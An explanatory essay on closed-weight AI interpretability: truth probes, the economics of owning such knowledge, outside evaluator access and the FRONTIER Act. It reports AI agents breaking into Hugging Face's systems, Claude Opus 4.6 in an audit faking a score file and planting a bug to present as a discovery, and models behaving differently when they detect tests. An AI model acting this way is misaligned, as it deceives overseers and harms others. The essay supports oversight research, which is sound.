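# Who benefits from knowledge about the internals of closed-weight AI models

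## What does it mean to own knowledge about a model's internals?

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, which are numbers learned in training. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps them on its own machines and lets others use the model through a product or an API (an interface that lets outside software send requests and receive answers). Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's main GPT models work this way. Some developers instead publish the weights, as Meta does with its Llama family, so anyone can download these open-weight models, run them and examine their internals.

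Closed weights greatly limit outside research. To find out how a model arrives at its answers, someone has to examine numbers that arise inside it as it runs, and with a closed-weight model normally only the developer can. But what the developer learns is harder to own than the machines in its data centre, because a discovery about one model often holds for others and can be copied with almost no effort. How much of this knowledge a developer can own depends on what kind it is and on what "own" means.

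### Weights, activations, probes and steering

A neural network passes numbers through a stack of layers. *Old Moats for New Models*, an economic analysis of competition in AI by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, describes a weight as a multiplier on the connection between two nodes of the network. The weight sets how much the result from one node counts in the next. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model's guesses about the next word come closer to real text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which include the weights and some other adjustable numbers.

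A model's weights stay the same from one question to the next, but its activations change because they are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. To process the sentence "The city of Paris is in France.", the model splits it into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, which every layer updates. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. The full stop at the end of that sentence therefore has 32 lists of 4,096 unlabelled numbers, one for each layer. Interpretability is the study of how weights and activations produce a model's behaviour, and much of it involves working out what such numbers stand for.

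A probe is one of the simplest tools for the job. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, wanted to know whether a model's activations differ between true and false statements. They put together large sets of plain sentences, some true and some false, ran them through Meta's LLaMA-2 models and recorded the activations over the closing punctuation mark at one of the middle layers. Then they averaged the lists for the true statements (μ⁺), averaged the lists for the false ones (μ⁻) and subtracted:

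θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

If each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, θ is an arrow, which researchers call a direction, from the middle of the false statements to the middle of the true ones. To classify a new statement, they measure how far its activations lie along this direction. The probe is the small classifier p(x) = σ(θ·x), where x is the new statement's list minus the overall average, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

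A probe like this could be detecting something other than truth, such as which cities and countries people tend to mention together. Marks and Tegmark therefore tested their probes on unrelated subjects. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes fitted on comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") correctly labeled more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

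Steering goes further than reading because the researcher changes the activations while the model runs. Marks and Tegmark gave the model a prompt with two statements about Spanish words, already labelled TRUE and FALSE, followed by a new statement for it to label. They then added a direction, θ, to the activations over the end of the new statement. On their scale, 0 means that nothing changed and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. A direction derived from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model, and 0.97 in the reverse experiment, where they subtracted θ from true statements. One result calls for some caution. A direction derived from text that differed only in how likely its final words were, and had nothing to do with truth, still scored 0.70 at making the model label false statements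 TRUE, which Marks and Tegmark could only partly explain.

### Rivalry and excludability

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one party's use leaves less of it for others, and excludable if its holder can prevent others from using it. The two properties give four kinds of good:

| | Holder can shut others out | Holder cannot readily shut others out |
|---|---|---|
| **One party's use leaves less for others** | Private good (a sandwich) | Common-pool resource (fish in the open sea) |
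| **One party's use leaves just as much for others** | Club good (subscription television) | Public good (national defence) |

Knowledge about a model's internals is non-rival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for others. For example, Poulis and colleagues reused Marks and Tegmark's sentences about cities to probe newer Llama models and Google's Gemma models, and Marks and Tegmark lost no knowledge as a result. Secrecy can't make this knowledge a private good in the strict sense, because private goods are rival. Closed weights can at most turn it from a public good, which is open to everyone, into a club good, which is also non-rival but can be withheld from people.

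How easily people can be excluded from a good is a matter of degree. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2020) describes the view of the political economists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom that excludability depends on the technology and institutions of the day rather than on the good itself, so a new device for keeping people out, or a change of policy, can alter it. For a model's internals, the device is the server that holds the weights. It keeps outsiders away from the activations, but it can't stop a researcher who has already seen a result from taking that knowledge to a job elsewhere.

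Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, apply the same categories to the models themselves. They class models as "quasi-public goods" because many people can use one at once, but the developer can still restrict access. A model runs on a limited stock of chips, so their theory includes a congestion point, beyond which users get in one another's way. A fact about how the model works has no congestion point, because a million people can use it as easily as one.

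Owning knowledge about a model's internals resembles owning a trade secret. A firm with a secret recipe needs no patent as long as the recipe stays secret. The law protects the firm against theft and against employees who break a confidence, but not against a competitor that works out the same recipe independently. This leaves a developer of closed models vulnerable, because its competitors have their own models to study. The arrangement looks more like a club if the developer shares what it knows with a few partners on terms it sets.

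A developer can still lose something by sharing what it knows. A technique that helps it repair its model faster than competitors repair theirs gives it an advantage, which shrinks as the technique spreads, even though the technique works as well as before. The developer's reason for secrecy is that it profits from being the only one that knows the technique.

### Why firms may pay for too little research

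Richard Nelson described the general problem in a 1959 paper on basic science. Nelson observed that a firm weighs the cost of research against what the firm itself will earn from it, but basic research also helps people who never pay the firm. A profit-seeking firm has no reason to count these benefits, which economists call spillovers, so some projects whose benefits to society would exceed their cost never start.

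Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, reached a similar conclusion by examining information as a commodity. Information is hard to sell because any single buyer can reproduce it at little or no cost and so break the seller's monopoly. Buyers also cannot judge what it is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it for free. A firm can keep information to itself only in part, since using it productively tends to reveal it and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Patents also offer only partial protection. In Arrow's example, tests show that a certain metal resists high heat. A patent might make people who use that metal pay. But the discovery may also prompt another inventor to test chemically related metals, and hardly any workable law could make that inventor pay for using it.

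Appropriability, the degree to which whoever pays for knowledge captures the benefit it creates, is missing here. Arrow concluded that a free-enterprise economy will underinvest in research because appropriability is limited, research is risky, and one piece of information can serve any amount of production. He expected the shortfall to be worst for basic research, which is used mainly as an input to more research. The shortfall is measured against an ideal level of spending, so firms can spend a good deal and still underinvest. Secrecy does not solve the problem because, as Arrow pointed out, to the extent that a firm keeps the value of a discovery for itself, others use the discovery too little.

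The argument has lasted, with amendments. The US National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of government support for computing research, considered several serious theoretical objections to public funding but still accepted the general presumption that markets alone invest too little in scientific and technological knowledge. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson stood by most of his original paper but admitted two mistakes. He had assumed that nobody could patent basic findings about nature, but US practice turned out to allow a fair amount of it. He had also half believed that basic research proceeds without much thought of practical use. The history of the transistor changed his mind. A team at Bell Laboratories built an amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, and William Shockley arrived at new physics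 by trying to explain why.

Nelson's second correction applies directly to closed models, because interpretability can be basic research and still begin with a fault in a product. A developer that studies its own model because the model gives false answers may recover some of its money immediately, even if others later learn what it found. That would somewhat weaken the underinvestment argument. How much depends on costs and returns, and will differ between a general theory of how models work and a repair to one of them.

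### Method, finding and artifact

"Knowledge about a model's internals" covers at least three different things, and the truth probe contains all of them.

The method is to collect true and false statements, record the activations over the closing punctuation, average them for each group, and subtract one average from the other. It isn't specific to LLaMA-2, so anyone with access to a language model's internals can follow it, and people have. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) starts from Marks and Tegmark's approach but uses the model's own "Yes" or "No" as the label instead of the correct answer. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) fits the difference-of-averages probe alongside three other kinds, across several models. This resembles Arrow's example of the inventor and the related metals, and Marks and Tegmark published their code and data without charging others to use the method. A published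 method may still leave out practical skill. Azoulay and colleagues stress that building these models involves craft that seldom appears in textbooks, such as a feel for which settings to try, and the same is probably true of examining them. For example, somebody has to choose the layer, and that choice matters a great deal.

The finding is a claim about the world, in this case that models represent truth along a direction. It can be stated in a sentence, so it spreads even more easily than the method. Its value to others depends on how widely it holds, which one team's work on one family of models cannot settle. Marks and Tegmark acknowledged that they had studied only LLaMA-2, and only simple, uncontroversial statements, for which "true" is hard to tell apart from "commonly believed". *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) had already reported that a second direction, at right angles to the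 first, also separates true answers from false ones better than chance, which suggests that a single direction does not capture everything. Later work has narrowed the claim, so a competitor that had paid for the 2023 version would have bought something true but less general than advertised. Poulis and colleagues find that truth directions are reliable mainly when a statement requires recalling a fact, and much less so when the model has to compute and hold intermediate results, as in multi-step arithmetic.

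The artifact is the fitted probe, a list of numbers. For Llama-3.1-8B it has 4,096 entries and belongs to one layer. The file is easy to copy, and it is non-rival, meaning that one person's use of it doesn't limit another's. But a probe is applied to a model's activations, which someone who can reach the model only through an API doesn't have. Even within its own model, a probe works reliably only under particular conditions. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes on simple statements about cities and tested them on the same kind of statement with a "not" in it. Between the fourth and tenth layers, the probes were almost perfect on the plain statements but classified almost all the negated ones backwards. In the middle layers the problem went away. A stolen probe would be worth very little without a note of the layer, token position and kind of statement it suits, and a thief with a different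 model would have to test whether it works there at all.

Closed weights protect an artifact well, although it is tied to those weights and may be of little use to anyone else. They give less protection to a method or a finding, which isn't tied to the weights in this way. To keep either one private, the developer has to rely on its staff not disclosing it and on nobody else discovering it independently.

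Whether a developer owns a piece of knowledge about its model therefore depends on whether others can obtain it (by reading about it, inferring it from outside or discovering it in a model of their own), whether it is useful to them, and whether the developer captures the benefits. A developer can capture the benefits even when others can obtain the knowledge. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that secrecy or patents will keep able competitors out of the AI business for long, but they expect the leading firms to profit anyway, because those firms control what a competitor needs to use an idea, above all computing power and data. Similarly, a developer could publish a method and still gain more from it than anyone else, if it has the most valuable model to use it on.

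## What can outsiders learn about a closed model?

The truth probe needs a model's activations, which customers of a closed-weight model don't receive. They get text, sometimes with a few probabilities, and some can pay the developer to train a private version of the model. A small number of outside evaluators see more under contract.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as token probabilities or some activations. White-box access is complete and includes the freedom to retrain the model. Almost everyone outside the developer works with black-box access.

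### Text outputs

Every provider of a closed model sells access to its text output, through a chat window such as ChatGPT's or an API. A researcher can ask whether Paris is in France, reword the question, translate it or surround it with false claims, and record when the answer changes. Patterns in the answers support guesses about how the model produces them. A model that gets a fact right in English but wrong in Swahili, for instance, may store the fact in a form that depends on English. But other mechanisms could produce the same pattern, and researchers can seldom tell which one did from text alone.

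*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) examines which scientific conclusions this kind of evidence can support. One difficulty is that the model may change between experiments. The paper cites a test of recognising prime numbers on which the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test on those versions of GPT-3.5, because they are no longer available.

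A researcher also can't tell which part of a product produced an answer. Besides the language model, the product may include a hidden system prompt (instructions the provider places before the user's message), a filter, a web search or a calculator. A chatbot may, for example, use a calculator to do sums that its language model can't do correctly. Anthropic publishes at least part of Claude's system prompt, a practice that Michaelov and colleagues describe as unusual.

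Providers could fix much of this by keeping old versions running under fixed names and offering the model without the surrounding product, as OpenAI once did with the original GPT-3. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that lets users specify an exact version and also commits to keeping it available. They conclude that a closed model can support behavioural interpretability (explanations inferred from inputs and outputs) "only in principle".

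The text a model produces is much better evidence that something is possible. A single correct proof of a hard theorem shows that the system can produce one, and a single dangerous answer shows that its safeguards can fail. Both results still hold for the version tested if the model later changes.

Outside evaluators sometimes also see a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. Charnock and colleagues note that this helps distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that refuses or underperforms. But a chain of thought is still an output, and it may not match the computation that produced the answer.

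### Token probabilities

Before a language model writes each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The text doesn't show these probabilities, so when a model labels a sentence TRUE, a reader can't tell whether it gave that word a probability of 51% or 99%.

Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something else. Leaves would be an unusual filling but would work, while water would not. A researcher who can compare the model's probabilities for "leaves" and "water" learns whether its predictions reflect this difference, even when the model would have written some third word. Asking the model which filling is more sensible instead measures its skill at answering questions, and its written reply need not match the probabilities it computes. A written reply has the same limitation in medical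 diagnosis, where a doctor would want to know how close the second most likely diagnosis came to the first.

Some APIs return probabilities for the text that the model writes, and OpenAI's has also returned a short list of likely alternatives for some models. This list is of little help if it includes neither of the words a researcher wants to compare, such as "leaves" and "water". Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 (released by AI21 Labs in 2021) that has let users choose which tokens to score or see the full set of probabilities. Providers have a reason to limit this access. A 2024 study cited by Charnock and colleagues recovered limited architectural facts about closed models through their APIs, and OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make this harder.

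### Fine-tuning through an API

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. When a provider offers it through an API, the customer uploads the examples, the provider trains a private copy on its own machines, and the customer sends questions to the copy. OpenAI began offering this for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 and for GPT-4o in 2024.

Fine-tuning lets an outsider experiment on a closed model as well as observe it. Suppose an evaluator suspects that a model can do a dangerous task but has learned to refuse. If a few dozen examples are enough to make a fine-tuned copy do the task well, the model probably had the ability already, since so little training is unlikely to have taught it. If thousands of examples barely help, the model probably lacked the ability. Similar experiments can show how much training it takes to undo a safety measure. They don't show where in the model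 the ability resides or which activations changed, because the outsider still receives only text. A provider that screens uploaded examples may also reject the ones an evaluator would want to use.

Charnock and colleagues classify custom fine-tuning as white-box access, along with access to activations and gradients. Fine-tuning sold commercially belongs at a lower level of access, because a provider can offer it without revealing any of the model's internals.

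### Activations, gradients and weights

A researcher who can read a model's activations can fit a truth probe and check whether the model represents a statement as false while calling it true. If she can also change the activations, she can steer the model and test whether a direction affects its answers or only correlates with them. A gradient measures how much a chosen output would change if one internal number changed slightly, so access to gradients lets her rank thousands of activations by their influence on the word "TRUE" without altering each one in turn.

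Nobody appears to sell access to a closed model's internal states, and Michaelov and colleagues say they are not aware of any closed model that provides them. They allow that a closed model can be sufficient "in principle" for behavioural work, but they answer "no" for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal steps behind a behaviour. Their statement about access concerns what providers offer to researchers in general, but a few developers have made private arrangements.

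Access to a model's full weights removes most of the remaining limits, but outsiders have that only for open-weight models. A researcher with this access can study how one layer's weights act on another layer's output, retrain the model however she likes, and keep a copy that no provider can alter or withdraw. Tracing where a behaviour came from often also requires the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. A few families of research models, such as Pythia and OLMo, come with both, but many open-weight models don't. The developer of a closed model has its weights, training data and checkpoints, so it has an advantage over outsiders in studying both the finished model and how it developed.

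### Inspecting a model without holding its weights

A developer can let others work with a model's internals without handing over the weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), supported by the US National Science Foundation, already offers this kind of access to widely used open-weight models, which it runs on shared machines. A researcher uses a companion tool, NNsight, to write a short program specifying which layer and token position she wants to read and any change she wants to make there. NDIF runs the model with those instructions and returns the numbers she asked for. Europe has a similar service, eDIF. Both spare researchers the cost of large computers, but neither reveals anything secret, since researchers with the right hardware could download the weights and run the models themselves.

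The same arrangement could work for a closed model. Charnock and colleagues recommend APIs that let approved evaluators use some grey-box and white-box tools while the parameters stay with the developer. If the API returned raw activations, a researcher could find the model's width by counting the numbers in each list, and a large collection of activations might help a competitor train an imitation. Returning only a probe's score would reveal far less, but evaluators could then run only the analyses the developer had planned for. This is a serious restriction because researchers often discover what to measure by exploring.

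Special hardware and cryptography might reduce the conflict. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's operator can't read. An evaluator could run confidential test questions on a developer's weights inside one, without either party seeing the other's material. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique, would let a developer prove, without revealing the weights, that it had run a stated computation. Charnock and colleagues think such tools could allow deeper access, but not yet reliably at scale. The tools need to handle large computations more efficiently, and secure enclaves still require all the parties to be online at the same time.

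The low-technology alternative is to bring the evaluators to the model. Companies in other industries use clean rooms, where visitors can examine sensitive material but can't take copies away. They also use clean teams, small groups who may see a company's secrets if they share only agreed conclusions and avoid conflicting work. Charnock and colleagues list similar measures that are routine elsewhere, including on-site document rooms, escorts and background checks.

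Researchers who visit a company in person may still be unable to investigate thoroughly. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate on site. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the visit, planned for two days, grew to six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They also had more material than they could read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

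### Security objections and the replies to them

Developers fear that evaluators will leave with valuable information. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the discussions, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worried about embedded staff taking proprietary information to rivals. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone who evaluates models for several companies may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

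Some of the risks concern misuse. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its safety classifiers (the filters that detect dangerous requests) learns how to get around them, and a leak of that knowledge would help attackers. Evaluators also sometimes work with "helpful-only" versions of a model, which don't refuse requests, and a malicious evaluator could use one to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues add that company staff have to set up the safeguards and supervise the evaluators, and the people who know how may not have time.

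They reply that other industries already manage comparable risks. A company can issue accounts that expire automatically, limit evaluators to the information their roles require, log every file they open and have them sign non-disclosure agreements. To save staff time, it can appoint one person to deal with the evaluators and follow a common standard instead of negotiating each visit separately.

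Evaluators will still remember a method that worked despite these measures, so developers also want rules for the evaluators themselves. According to Reuters, the rules under discussion in October included having lab employees watch evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Such a ban would be hard on a field of a handful of small organisations, and would leave fewer people able to compare companies' practices.

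Charnock and colleagues also argue that the benefits of wider access may outweigh its drawbacks, because companies often volunteer for assessments the law doesn't require. But this suggests only that companies find the access they now grant worthwhile, and for outside evaluators that has often meant black-box access for a few days. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such arrangements don't show that a company would gain from letting outsiders examine its model's activations for months.

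The case for deeper access depends on what short tests miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also warns that a model may behave differently when it detects a test (evaluation awareness), which makes its outputs poor evidence of how it behaves at other times. Apollo Research has an interest in the matter because it offers the kind of evaluation it recommends, but its point about timing is hard to dispute. Still, access to internals and records does not fix every weakness of testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results are informative about settings other than the one tested.

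The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to fill this gap. The lowest combines black-box access with minimal information and might suit a minor update. The highest combines white-box access with comprehensive information, and they suggest it for models whose abilities jump sharply or whose release depends on the evaluation.

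### What embedded evaluators may inspect

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises the commitment as employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. If the companies gave evaluators all of that access, a few outsiders would see almost everything the developers' own researchers see.

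Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators would be able to observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as the first evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leading the work, but as of October it had not settled the standards for access, reporting and funding. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. These ties are hard to reconcile with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic said it was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

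OpenAI's arrangements are more definite. On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine. Apollo Research and Transluce give the length of their own visits in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

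| Assessor | Subject of the assessment | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training runs, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire will also publish |
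| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in a test) | Six weeks on site, with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |

Depending on the task, assessors can receive checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documents. This access is in one respect deeper than what most open-weight models allow, since people who download a model rarely get its training data or checkpoints. Apollo Research's access includes the results of reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) with the available reasoning traces, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.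 Apollo can also query intermediate checkpoints.

However, much of this consists of records and outputs, not activations. Of the four, only Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools, has an assignment that centres on the model's internals. OpenAI promises it "deep access", a phrase that Mother Jones criticises as vague. Goodfire's terms are therefore the hardest of the four to judge.

The access also falls short of an employee's. Apollo Research may examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and it may speak only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise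 State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that outsiders discover what they have failed to ask about by talking with staff.

OpenAI responded that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi considers the assessors well chosen and the work valuable, but concludes that the programme doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. That seems right on the published terms, because assessors need permission to talk to most staff and can see only certain models for certain months, restrictions that an employee wouldn't usually face.

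### Knowing without publishing

The September pledges also covered publication. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". But the two people who spoke to Reuters said that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would reach their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted confidential information redacted but did not want approval over whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

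Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research can report its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo Research may then explain how the removal affects what readers can judge. Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes the same facts independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

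An evaluator can know something important about a model and be unable to tell anyone. In economic terms, the knowledge is still a club good, because the developer has shared it with one more party while academics and competitors still can't use it. Publication could give them access, but a report can state a conclusion without including enough detail for others to build on. Apollo Research will assess, among other claims, whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion. If the assessment confirmed that it could and OpenAI redacted the evidence, other developers would benefit from learning that detection is possible, but they would still have to work out how to do it.

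The division between artifacts and knowledge is clearer in interpretability work. If Goodfire finds a direction in an OpenAI model that indicates cheating during training, the direction is an artifact and can stay on OpenAI's servers. Goodfire might publish the general finding that such a direction exists. Its staff will also learn which of their techniques work on a frontier model, and they will keep that experience when they leave, regardless of the contract's terms on documents.

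Evaluators may also hold back for reasons outside their contracts. METR and Redwood Research said they had changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions beyond OpenAI's redactions of nonpublic information. But they acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

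Employees have similar worries. OpenAI dismissed three people in autumn 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Whichever account is correct, staff who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less, so a larger share of what outsiders learn will come through the approved route.

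### The FRONTIER Act

All of these arrangements are voluntary, including the White House accord of September 2026, in which leading AI companies agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. *The FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House, 2026) would make outside verification compulsory for the largest developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It defines a frontier model as one whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

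Under the version they introduced, the government would license independent verification organisations, and every "very large frontier developer" would have to retain one. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, the organisation would have access to unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the government. This would remove the developer's power to decide, request by request, what to withhold, which is the main weakness of the voluntary programmes. The value of this access for interpretability could depend a good deal on whether "materials" includes activations and weights. The verifier and the government would know more, but other researchers would still depend on whatever the verifier or developer made public.

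The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce and the Science, Space, and Technology committees the day it was introduced. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a November hearing and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a vote in December. The plan has since changed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement.

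One of the changes affects how much access states could demand. The July bill would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in several areas, including third-party audits. The version Trahan summarized on 19 November would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), although she had not released the full text by the end of that month. Under that version, a state could require deeper inspection than Congress does. Utah legislators are already considering mandatory audits and how to avoid conflicts of interest when a company chooses and pays its own auditor.

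Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, which may help Trahan's version. But *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that, at a debate on 1 December, a Republican legislator from Utah was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within twelve months, and a privacy advocate did not expect one to be signed by then. The head of a technology trade group expected some federal action but questioned how comprehensive it would be. He also said that lawmakers first need to decide what an AI audit should measure.

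## What does a developer gain from studying its own model?

A developer can examine its own model without anyone else's permission. It can use what it finds to check the model before release, correct its training, monitor for misuse after release, and perhaps sell explanations of the model's behavior. The evidence for these uses is uneven. Google and Anthropic have published costs and error rates for monitoring, but the case for selling explanations still rests largely on a plan that Anthropic's chief executive announced in 2025.

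### Auditing a model before release

Before releasing a model, a developer tests it for behaviour such as lying, cheating at tasks or helping with attacks. Testers mostly read what the model writes, which leaves out much of the computation behind it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, describes a tool for reading some of that missing computation, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens. Given the activations at one layer and one token, the J-lens produces a ranked list of words that those activations make the model more likely to write, immediately or later.

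The name comes from the Jacobian, a table of gradients. A small change to one of a token's numbers at a middle layer alters the numbers at the final layer, both for that token and for the tokens after it, and the Jacobian records by how much. For every layer ℓ, the researchers compute these tables at many positions in 1,000 prompts and average them:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of numbers for token t at layer ℓ, and h_final,t′ is the final layer's list for the same token or a later one. Averaging over many prompts isolates an activation's general tendency to lead to a word, while a table from a single prompt partly reflects how the model is using a concept in that prompt.

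To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ, which gives an estimate of its effect on the final layer. They then apply the model's own last step, a table called W_U that converts final-layer numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

The norm function rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting the tokens by probability gives the list of words.

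In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The model wrote only the sentence, but the J-lens showed "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones. Such words might only accompany a calculation that happens elsewhere, so the researchers also edited the activations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the model answered 6 instead of 8.

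Unlike the truth probe, which needs labelled examples of the one property it detects, the J-lens needs none, so auditors can use it to find concepts that nobody thought to look for. But it only detects concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection" (an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads) appears as two separate words, and the lens doesn't show how words relate to each other. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and the researchers can't interpret some later ones either. They also warn that a well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the part of the model's activity that the lens can read.

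The researchers applied the lens to transcripts from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model was asked to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. The lens showed "realistic" over the sentence in which the model settled on the edit, and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. In another transcript, the model failed to find a bug in a codebase and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the text turned to this plan, and "fake" before the model had written any word connected with deception.

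An auditor who read the first transcript would have caught the edit to the score file without the lens. The lens adds evidence about intent, since a model that had merely confused two files would presumably not produce "manipulation" as it typed. That could matter a good deal to a developer deciding whether its model is clumsy or dishonest. But each case is a single transcript, and the paper doesn't report how often such words appear when a model fabricates data or when it edits a file honestly. An auditor would want to know both rates.

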